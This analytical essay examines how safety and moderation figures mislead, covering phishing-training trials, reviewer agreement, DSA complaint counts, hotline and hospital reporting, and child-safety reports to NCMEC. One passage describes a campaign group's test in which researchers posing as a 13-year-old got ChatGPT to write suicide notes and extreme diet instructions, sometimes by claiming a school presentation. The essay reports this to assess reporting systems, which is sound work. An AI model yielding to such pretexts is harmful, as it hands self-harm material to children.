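*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed such a test at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. It covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of simulated attacks in 2023. The health system randomly assigned staff to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or tailored to the message. In the fifth, the control group, they saw only an error page.

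On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for the message and other factors, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval, 5% to 14%). The training therefore probably had a real but small effect. The choice of message affected clicking far more, as four of the ten messages show.

| Subject of the fake message | Control group that clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
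|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

If an employer had sent the vacation message in January, trained everyone, and sent the password message in June, the click rate would have fallen from about 31% to about 2%. Nearly all of that fall would have happened without the training, but the employer could not have known this without a control group.

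Low attention probably explains part of the weak result. Staff completed 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. The evidence that raising completion would help is mixed. Among people assigned interactive pages, those who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but among people assigned static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds.

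Employees chose whether to finish the training, so neither figure comes from random assignment. People who complete an exercise may already be more careful, and only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several. Ho and colleagues doubt that this selection explains everything, because it should have produced similar patterns for both kinds of page. Either way, the number of completed sessions was a poor predictor of who would resist the next attack.

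The health system also required a yearly online security course, which is closer to what companies usually report. On average, 83.7% of employees were up to date with it when a simulated attack arrived. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked. Those who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue.

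That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group. The data would look the same if the course had given everyone equal and permanent protection. But earlier studies found that what people learn from such training fades within months, so permanent protection would be surprising.

### How far the result applies to moderators

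Ho and colleagues' figure of 1.7 points is not an estimate of how much a week of supervised practice helps a new reviewer, and that effect could be much larger. They studied one organisation and short exercises that staff could close at once. A nurse who opens a fake email is busy with something else, and deciding whether messages are genuine is a small part of the job. A moderator judges content all day and can get regular corrections from colleagues.

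The experiment also measured behaviour, in the form of clicks, rather than theft of data or money. Someone who clicks may still refuse to type in a password. For moderators, the equivalent would be their decisions on real or realistic cases, which a company can test without waiting for someone to be harmed.

The lesson about method applies to other training better than the percentage does. Many staff can complete a course while their behaviour barely changes, and improvement over time is weak evidence that the training worked unless an untrained group takes the same test. Ho and colleagues also cite a controlled 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, in which Daniele Lain and colleagues found no benefit from similar training and some sign of harm.

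### Testing reviewers on the same cases

Defenders of training can fairly reply that a course built around a specific task should improve performance on it, and that this is easy enough to check. One way is to have two reviewers judge the same cases independently and compare how often they agree before and after training. If they apply the same rules in the same way, they should usually reach the same decision.

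Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree on most cases by chance. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an invented test, two reviewers judge 100 conversations before a course and another 100 of similar difficulty after it. Each reviewer flags 40 conversations in each set.

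| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 25 | 34 |
| Only one flags | 30 | 12 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 54 |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The probability that both reviewers flag a conversation or both clear it by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa therefore rises from 0.18/0.48 = 0.375 before the course to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75 after it. The two reviewers now disagree on 12 cases instead of 30, but a count of flags would not change because each reviewer flags as many conversations as before.

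Practice alone may account for some of the gain. If a second pair of reviewers, who had not yet taken the course, went from 0.375 to 0.50 on the same two sets of cases, the training would account for only 0.25 points of the first pair's 0.375-point improvement. A real test would need many pairs and enough cases, since an observed agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 30 cases, compared with nine with 100.

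The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of message did in the phishing trial. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a set of safe ones but disagreed on 163 in a set that had drawn moderation. A company could therefore raise its agreement score by putting more easy cases in the second test. The second test should also leave out the examples used in the course, as *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of AI moderation, did when it reported agreement between its human labellers.

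*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind for a different task, classifying how Chinese government policies change. Coders take a blind test on 30 pairs of policy texts, study 90 other worked examples with written reasons, and then take the test again. Two newly trained coders reached a kappa of 0.667 on whether the texts in each pair concerned the same policy area, and 0.519 on the harder question of how the policy had changed.

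Agreement between reviewers still doesn't prove that they are right. In a separate check by Chang and colleagues, two coders agreed with each other on 88% of the simpler judgments, but each matched the original reference answers only about 43–45% of the time. The reference answers followed an older, looser rule, and both coders had applied the newer one. A moderation company that changed its policy without updating its answer key would have the same problem. It needs to compare reviewers' decisions with current expert decisions as well as with each other.

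*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reports such a comparison, in which researchers rechecked a sample of 500 comments that trained reviewers had already judged. At most 2% of the flagged comments appeared to be within the rules, while 8% of the cleared comments may have broken them. The researchers had no reviewer training and saw less of the surrounding conversation than the reviewers did, so some of these apparent errors may be the researchers' mistakes.

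High agreement can even come from worse moderation. Reviewers who learn to flag every slur will agree almost perfectly, but they will also flag people who quote a slur to condemn it. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), a study of hate-speech labelling, warns that training can raise agreement but suppress meaningful differences in how people interpret the same words. A test should therefore include some cases that experts consider ambiguous, with the results for those cases reported separately, so that reviewers gain nothing by pretending to be certain.

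OpenAI may already have much of the data for such a test, because its experts check reviewers' decisions and retrain people whose errors form a pattern. Its report for 2024 describes those checks but doesn't give the error rates before or after retraining.

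## User complaints: why their number rises and falls

Companies don't set the number of user complaints directly, as they do the number of moderators and the length of their training, but their choices affect whether victims notice harm, can find the complaint form and expect an answer. Complaint totals therefore depend on these choices as well as on how much harm occurs. If people report fewer threats this year, they may have received fewer, or they may have reported a smaller share of those they received.

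A complaint here means a user's report that something on a service is harmful, illegal or against the rules. In the DSA, a report of illegal content is a "notice", and a "complaint" is a challenge to a moderation decision, such as an appeal by a banned user.

### From harm to complaint

Let E be the number of harmful events on a service in a given period, and n the share that victims notice. Among the victims who notice, a share k know how to report, and a share w of those think it worth the trouble. The number of justified complaints, Q, is then

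Q = E × n × k × w

In the first year of an invented example, a social network hides its report option three menus deep. The table compares that year with two possible second years.

| Case | E | n | k | w | Complaints Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 500 |
| Second year, button beside every message | 5,000 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Second year, option buried deeper | 20,000 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 250 |

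When the company puts a reporting button beside every message, the share of these victims who know how to report quadruples, so complaints double even though harm halves. If the company instead buries the option deeper, complaints halve while harm doubles. Ranking the two second years by complaints would therefore make the less harmful year look worse.

The other shares can change too. People notice a threat at once, but they may not find out for months that a stranger has turned their photo into a sexual image. People who never heard back about their last complaint are less likely to send another, so a company that ignores its users can lower w and therefore next year's total. Real totals also include mistaken and malicious complaints, and a single notorious post can attract thousands.

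### How DSA notice counts depend on the form

Large platforms usually have a report menu for breaches of their own rules, and Article 16 of the DSA also requires a way to report illegal content. A threat can break both the law and the rules, so whether it adds to the count of legal notices may depend on which route the user took. Trujillo and colleagues cite research showing that platforms often ask users to classify content in legal terms, although few users have the expertise. Some people will give up when asked to do this.

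For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues compared each company's own transparency report with the public DSA Transparency Database. Both record the actions that followed Article 16 notices, so they should roughly agree. The last column divides the company's reported figure by its number of EU users.

| Platform | Actions, company report | Actions, EU database | Company figure per million users |
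|---|---|---|---|
| X | 388,095 | None under this label | 5,990 |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 | 870 |
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 590 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 540 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 | 310 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 30 |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 | 16 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 | 9 |

X and LinkedIn have EU audiences of similar size, about 65 million and 55 million, but X reported 800 times as many actions. Some of that gap may be real, since people on LinkedIn mostly write under their own names in front of colleagues and employers. But LinkedIn has 50 times as many entries in the database as actions in its report, so its count depends heavily on who compiled it.

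Snapchat's figures differ by a factor of almost 600. It ranks sixth of the eight platforms on its own report and first on the database. Labelling is a likely cause. Snapchat may have recorded ordinary in-app reports as legal notices in the database but as enforcement of its own rules in the report. That would fit the figures for actions it took on its own initiative, where the gap runs the other way, with 19.8 million in the report and about 0.7 million in the database. But labelling can't be the whole explanation, because the second gap is about ten times as large as the first in absolute terms.

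X's entries are also missing partly because of how it filled in its records. It sent the database about 220,000 records, all about illegal content, without specifying what type of notice had prompted them. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X handle the two kinds of reporting, and that companies interpret the same duties differently.

These figures all count actions, which are far fewer than notices. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, from the International Network Against Cyber Hate, compares earlier filings. Facebook had received 113,638 notices in a broad category of illegal content. About 16% led to a removal or restriction, nearly always because the content broke Facebook's rules rather than the law. Instagram's share was about 21%. Some of the rest may have been valid notices that Meta wrongly dismissed.

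Companies also use different categories. TikTok counted 22,429 user reports of illegal hate speech, YouTube counted 7,869 notices under "hate and harassment", and Meta had no separate category for either. OpenAI sorts notices by the violation the user alleged, even when its reviewers find a different one or none. A rise in notices about violence could therefore mean only that more users picked that option.

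### Why chatbot misuse produces few complaints

When someone misuses an AI system in a private chat, often no one else sees the conversation. A person who gets a chatbot to write 500 scam messages has no reason to complain about the result. The people who receive the messages may tell their bank, but they may never suspect that a chatbot was involved. The chatbot company then receives almost no complaints, however many people lose money.

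The complaints a company does receive may also be about something other than misuse. A user who is refused help with a legitimate task has a reason to complain and a conversation to show as evidence. If a company makes its model more cautious, misuse could fall while complaints rise.

Users are sometimes the victims, for instance when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, and they could then report it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether anyone would answer such a report. Brandstätter (2025) covered the results on 30 October 2025 in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

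CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how, on 16 September 2025, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. When ChatGPT hesitated, they sometimes wrote that the material was for a presentation. It produced fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets. The next day, the researchers sent the 20 most harmful answers to OpenAI, one by one, through its online reporting form for EU users.

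They received one reply over the following two weeks. It came after seven days and did not indicate which of the 20 reports it was about. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI on the test.

If OpenAI answered each report independently with a 50% chance, the probability of getting at most one reply to 20 reports would be about 1 in 50,000. But these reports came from one account on one day, so a single decision to treat them as duplicates could explain the lack of replies. OpenAI may also have reviewed them without writing back. The DSA requires companies to confirm that they have received a notice of illegal content and to tell the sender what they decided, but this may not have applied to every report, since some of the answers may have been harmful without being illegal. The test is good evidence that a child could report dangerous answers and hear almost nothing, but it can't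 establish how often that happens.

OpenAI's current help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, offers reporting inside the product and a form for illegal content. OpenAI asks people to write in English and says it will reply in English to those who don't, which may discourage some users, since the EU has 24 official languages. The page also lists 185.6 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from the 159.1 million on the Commission's list. That growth could raise complaints by a sixth without any change in how often people come to harm.

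### When more reports are a good sign

If people's willingness to report varies more than the amount of harm, an organisation with many reports may be safer than one with few. Researchers have tested this idea in studies of company hotlines and hospitals.

US law has required listed companies to have an internal channel for whistleblowers since 2002. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 of these companies. More than half concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and under 1% concerned accounting. The researchers set out two rival predictions, that more reports might mean more wrongdoing and so more lawsuits later, or that they might let managers fix problems before anyone sued.

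The data supported the second prediction. Companies with more reports later had fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and for smaller amounts. Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, based on more than 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The figures below are for a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, roughly a company's typical distance from the average.

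| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

These are associations, because companies weren't randomly assigned to have busy hotlines. Serious wrongdoing should increase both reports and lawsuits, which makes the negative association between them more striking. But good management could explain it, because careful managers may both encourage reports and obey the law. Companies with busier hotlines were also more profitable and tended to have stronger governance. All the data came from clients of one hotline provider, NAVEX Global, and the researchers couldn't read the reports.

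Some managers take the opposite view of a high count. NAVEX Global (2018) wrote that many executive teams had a goal of zero reports, which is easy to reach if employees don't know that the hotline exists. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) mentions managers who changed the hotline's phone number to get fewer calls, a real workplace equivalent of the buried report button in the invented example.

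A hotline that receives many reports can still mislead if nobody acts on them. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), which describes a laboratory experiment, warns that such systems may create an "erroneous impression of compliance" where misconduct is common.

The hospital evidence is more mixed. England's health service has collected staff reports of patient safety incidents, including near misses, since 2003. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared reporting rates at all acute hospitals in England over 18 months with other measures of quality. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better results on safety culture in a staff survey and better ratings for risk management. But there was no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates adjusted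 for the mix of patients.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) measured the strength of these links in a larger study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, which examined 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts. They compared the trusts using data for 2011. For each link, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

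| Compared with a trust's reporting rate | Correlation | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Unlikely |
| Staff hear what changed after reports | 0.20 | Unlikely |
| Staff say the trust punishes those involved | −0.18 | Unlikely |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 | Yes |
| Adjusted death rate | −0.01 | Yes |

Reporting rates were more closely linked to how encouraged staff felt than to the incidents they had seen. But even the strongest link was weak, and staff surveys are an imperfect measure of what happens on the wards. *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting*, a machine-learning study of English hospitals, also had limited success predicting incident reports from staff surveys.

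The hospital data don't clearly repeat the lawsuit result either. The abstract by Howell and colleagues links more reporting to fewer legal claims, but in their main analysis chance could explain that link, and trusts with more reports of actual harm had more claims. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. By the same reasoning, a rise in complaints to a company isn't proof of a healthy culture or of danger.

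Unlike the users of an online service, nurses and employees work in the organisation they report on, often know its procedures and may see the results of their reports. A user who receives one abusive message has less reason to help the company improve.

### Asking people who never complained

Criminologists face the same gap between harm and reports, because police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or the police found. Victim surveys avoid this problem by asking a random sample of the public what happened to them and whether they told the police. The US National Crime Victimization Survey found that police had learned of about 45% of violent crimes in 2023. Such a survey estimates both E × n, the harm that people noticed, whether or not they reported it, and k × w, the share of that harm that led to a report.

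Meta carried out a similar survey of Instagram users in 2021. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described it to the US Senate in 2023. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous seven days. Among users of all ages who had a bad or harmful experience that week, only about 1% reported it. At that rate, one more report for every hundred bad experiences would double the number of complaints Instagram receives.

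Surveys need large samples when the harm is rare. Suppose the social network in the invented example has a million users and each harmful event has a different victim. In the first year, 5,000 people, or 0.5% of users, notice that they were harmed. A survey of 2,000 users would include about ten of them. If harm halved, the next survey would include about five, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 20,000 people in each survey, the numbers would be about 100 and 50, and the fall would be clear.

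People also forget events or place them in the wrong month, and those who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse. Surveys can't count harm that victims never noticed, which is a serious limit when the subject is chatbots. People can report losing money to a scam, but they seldom know whether an AI system wrote the message. Surveys work better when the chatbot's user is the victim. For example, eSafety's survey of children about AI companions could add questions on whether a companion had encouraged self-harm and whether the child had told anyone.

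### Finding new harms and timing the response

A single complaint can still be valuable despite these problems. Filters mostly look for kinds of abuse that a company already knows about, but a user can describe one that nobody has named yet. A company can investigate a new type of scam from one clear example, without knowing what share of victims reported it.

Some of the most useful complaints may look weak. In the hotline data, Welch and Stubben found that second-hand reports and reports with few details were especially helpful in avoiding lawsuits and fines. Some employees wrote little because they wanted to see whether anyone would talk to them. For a chatbot, a second-hand report might come from a parent or teacher who has seen a worrying conversation on a child's phone. That person could not use a form that accepts reports only from the account holder.

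Complaints can also show how quickly a company responds, if it records when each one arrived and when it answered. But a published median can mislead. OpenAI's median time for a broad category of notices is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of one hour, and two others have three notices each, with medians of 50 and 90 hours. The published figure would be 50 hours, although the company dealt with about half of all the notices within an hour.

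Leaving out unanswered complaints can distort the result in the other direction. In CCDH's test, the median response time for answered reports would be seven days, but this would exclude the 19 reports that got no reply. The share of all complaints answered within a day or a week would include them.

Outsiders can check such figures by sending their own complaints, as CCDH did. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, used a stricter version of this method on social platforms. It reported only content that a legal review had already classified as illegal. HateAid's cases weren't a representative sample, but such a test can show whether a platform decided correctly as well as how long it took.

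## Reports to the authorities: the case of child-safety reports

Companies must report some of the harm they find to the authorities. In the United States, the largest channel is NCMEC's CyberTipline, which takes reports of apparent child sexual abuse material. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how many reports they file.

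The number of child-safety reports can be a misleading measure of harm. In 2025 one company filed more than a million reports, almost all of them mistaken, and the early ones helped convince the public that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. A report does seem more closely tied to harm than a banned account, because it concerns a serious crime that police may be able to investigate.

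### From a matched image to an arrest

Companies mostly find abuse material with hash matching or classifiers. Hash matching can only find images that someone has already confirmed as abuse. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes (digital fingerprints) of such images with 78 companies. Classifiers can also find new material.

The company then files a report, usually through an automated link. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, labels new files with details such as the child's likely age, and passes the report to police in that area. About 77% of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the US. Many US reports go to 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children, which investigate them, hand them to local police or close them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains that officers may need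 a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company has viewed it.

Few reports lead to an arrest. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people from technology companies, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations. They cite estimates that 5% to 7.6% of reports sent to US task forces result in an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed with sexual images. Software can file a report in milliseconds, but an investigation takes months, so a report that led to neither outcome was not necessarily worthless. Many interviewees believed that police would find more abusers if they could investigate every report fully.

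### What the law punishes

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after actually learning of it. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. For smaller companies, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. The section sets no fine for reporting something harmless.

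Companies don't have to search for abuse material, and they have "sole discretion" over what they put in a report. A company can therefore lawfully file no reports because it never looks, or file thousands that don't identify a suspect or a place.

Changes in the law can sharply raise or lower the number of reports. In 2024, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended companies' duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement, where an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Companies filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the rise directly to the act. In the EU, privacy rules made voluntary scanning unlawful in December 2020, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58%. Abuse itself is unlikely to have fallen that much. A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again, but it expired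 on 3 April 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

Report counts also depend on how companies file. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 but a little over 20 million in 2024. Meta (2026) says that much of the drop came from its decision to group copies of the same viral image into one report. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures measure neither the prevalence of a crime nor the number of children abused.

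### Amazon's million reports

Amazon collects pictures and videos from the public web to train its AI models. It scans them for known abuse material, removes any matches before training and reports them to NCMEC through a separate account, Amazon AI Services. That account filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and about 380,000 in the first half of 2025.

The CyberTipline's form has a single "Generative AI" box, which Amazon ticked. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The article's headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

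Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, doubted this reading. She and her colleagues had found that companies ticked the box for different reasons. The user might have generated an abuse image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an old image along with a prompt. Or the company might have found the image in its training data.

Bloomberg's reporters found the explanation in January 2026. In The Star's version of their story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had compared training data with a database of known images of real victims. At least 78% of the AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 therefore did not concern AI-generated images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC to replace the single box with more precise options.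 NCMEC replied that it was already modernising its system, but that the quality of its data depended on what companies chose to submit. Amazon, for example, had not sent the files or their digital fingerprints.

Most of the matches were also wrong. This kind of software can look for similar images as well as identical ones, so someone has to set a threshold for similarity, and Amazon deliberately set a loose one. Amazon later had people check all 1,098,047 of the year's reports from the scan and gave the results in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Amazon, 2026). Only 4,376 reports concerned real abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives.

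Amazon's main defence is that it found and removed the material before training, which the law did not require. It also said it knew of no case in which its models had produced such material. A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because losing a harmless picture from a collection of billions hardly matters. It makes much less sense for reporting, because NCMEC has to process every mistake.

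Amazon also said in January that it had no information about the data's origin that could help investigators. In April, however, it gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed images, which seems to weaken that defence. With them, NCMEC could have requested takedowns months earlier. By August, people were checking matches from the public web before Amazon reported them, and the reports included the addresses.

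The retraction cut Amazon's 2025 total from 1,120,171 reports to 26,500, according to Amazon's annual figures, without changing the amount of abuse. NCMEC published its annual report about a month after Amazon's letter but still included the 1.1 million in its AI total.

### What the other AI-linked reports describe

NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025. Its published breakdown leaves out Amazon's reports, and each figure is a minimum.

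| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| User altered or manipulated an abuse file with AI, without a prompt | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| User uploaded an image and wrote a prompt to create abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| User generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

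These categories add up to about 330,000, although taking 1.1 million from 1.5 million leaves 400,000. Rounding can't explain a gap of that size.

The category closest to the newspaper headline, users who generated or possessed AI-generated material, has 7,000 reports, less than half a percent of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, since some of the 133,000 unclear reports may belong there. The largest category is also ambiguous. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* defines it as users who "engage with or alter" an abuse file, which could include someone who uploads an existing image to a chatbot without creating anything new.

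The total without Amazon made news in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) covered an analysis by Childlight, a child-safety institute, which compared the 400,000 with 4,700 in 2023. EconoTimes noted that these figures count tips, not victims or images. NCMEC only began tracking AI in 2023, so some of the 85-fold rise may have come from companies learning to mark reports as AI-related.

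Separate evidence indicates that the problem is growing. The IWF, a British hotline that finds and removes abuse images, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The count depends on how hard the IWF looks, but it is better evidence of growth than a ticked box because it covers identified images.

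### The rise at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two developers' own figures have also climbed steeply.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 947 reports | |
| First half of 2025 | 75,027 reports | 613 pieces of content |
| Second half of 2025 | | 5,005 pieces of content |
| First half of 2026 | 126,597 reports | 15,079 reports |

The number of reports may rise because there is more abuse or because there are more users. It may also rise when a chatbot starts accepting images, since people can then upload known abuse material, which hash matching finds easily. A new classifier can find material that was there before but matched no known hash. A company that hires more reviewers can confirm and report more of what its software flags.

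OpenAI's count rose 79-fold between the first halves of 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT's audience grew far more slowly, and it seems unlikely that users became dozens of times more inclined to break this law within a year. Image uploads and better detection are more plausible causes of most of the rise. The 69% increase over the following year is harder to interpret because user growth or more abuse could explain much of it.

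According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), hash matching, which detects copies of known images, produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports, or 84%, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming, which leaves 254 unexplained. Most of the reports are therefore about images already in circulation. They show that people upload such images to Claude but are not evidence that Claude produced any.

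Anthropic now publishes the number of reports it makes, whereas earlier in 2026 it published the number of pieces of content it had reported. One report can contain several images, and several reports can contain the same image, so the increase from 5,005 to 15,079 does not mean that either number tripled.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,226 pieces of content in 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. Neither figure is a count of offenders. In its report for early 2025, OpenAI said that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that its count includes follow-up reports with new information about serious cases.

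Figures from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, suggest how far the number of reports can exceed the number of users reported. The company filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. NCMEC complained that they lacked important details, and Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote that the company had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users by 10 January 2026. If those users account for all the 2025 reports, xAI filed nearly five reports per user. He also wrote that xAI had filed 127,000 reports in 2026 by late April, but not whether this included the resubmitted ones. If it did, corrections to 2025 reports increased the 2026 total.

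A better detection tool can also lower the number of reports. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that it estimates would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If a company reported everything its classifier flagged, switching to the new one would nearly halve its reports without missing more abusive images.

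### How too many reports can hide the good ones

Amazon's false reports wasted NCMEC's time and misled the public. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) described how excessive reporting can do more serious harm by making even accurate reports useless. He studied banks, which must tell the US government about transfers that look like money laundering and can be fined if they miss one.

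In his model, a bank checks a transfer and gets a signal that it is either suspicious or innocent. The signal is sometimes wrong. In an invented example, 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. After a suspicious signal, the chance of laundering is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%

After an innocent signal it is 0.11%. The bank then compares the cost of reporting with the risk of staying silent. Let β be the chance that the transfer is laundering, I the chance that the government would uncover laundering in an unreported transfer, F the fine and c the cost of preparing a report. The bank reports whenever

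β × I × F > c

Suppose a report costs $50 and I is 1%. With a fine of $1 million, not reporting a suspicious transfer costs the bank $833 on average, so the bank reports it. Not reporting an innocent-looking transfer costs only $11, so the bank doesn't report it. If the government raises the fine to $5 million, not reporting an innocent-looking transfer costs $56, more than the $50 report, so the bank reports every transfer.

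The government sees only whether a report exists, not how worried the bank was. In the model, the government's best level of effort on a transfer is proportional to the chance that the transfer is money laundering. The table shows the effect of the higher fine.

| | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transfers reported | 10.8% | 100% |
| Chance that a reported transfer is laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
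| Chance that the government uncovers laundering in a reported transfer | 74% | 9% |
| Share of all laundering prosecuted | 67% | 9% |

With the higher fine, the government prosecutes no more laundering than if banks never reported. A very low fine also fails, because the bank then saves money by not checking transfers. If each check costs $10, the fine in this example has to be at least about $171,000.

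Takáts's result assumes that a bank can't convey everything it knows in a short report, that it is never certain its suspicions are right, and that nobody can reconstruct those suspicions afterwards. It also assumes that banks are fined for failing to report but not for false alarms. He proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would think before filing.

His evidence came from the United States, where fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks filed more reports every year, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. The Treasury's financial crime unit complained that banks were filing "defensive" reports regardless of how suspicious a transfer was. This evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. Prosecutors may have turned to other crimes, particularly after the attacks of September 2001, and nobody can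 measure the true amount of laundering well.

Evidence from Italy suggests otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with those at banks that weren't inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. But an inspection can also teach a bank what to look for, so the study doesn't establish how a bigger fine would affect reporting.

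### How well the model fits child-safety reports

As in the model, penalties for CyberTipline reporting are lopsided: US law fines companies for failing to report but not for false alarms. Companies can also file these reports very cheaply, and Takáts warns that falling reporting costs can lead to excessive reporting too. In the example, if software cuts the cost of a report from $50 to one cent, the bank reports everything once the fine passes about $900. That is far below the fine needed to make it check transfers, so no level of fine would produce careful, selective reports. Amazon's automated filing looks much like this indiscriminate reporting.

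Fear of fines explains Amazon's behavior less well. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company of its size, and Amazon says it cast a wide net to avoid missing anything. Banks also have to monitor transfers, whereas technology companies have to report only what they actually know about, so a company that feared fines could scan less. A fee for each report could therefore backfire by rewarding companies that never scan.

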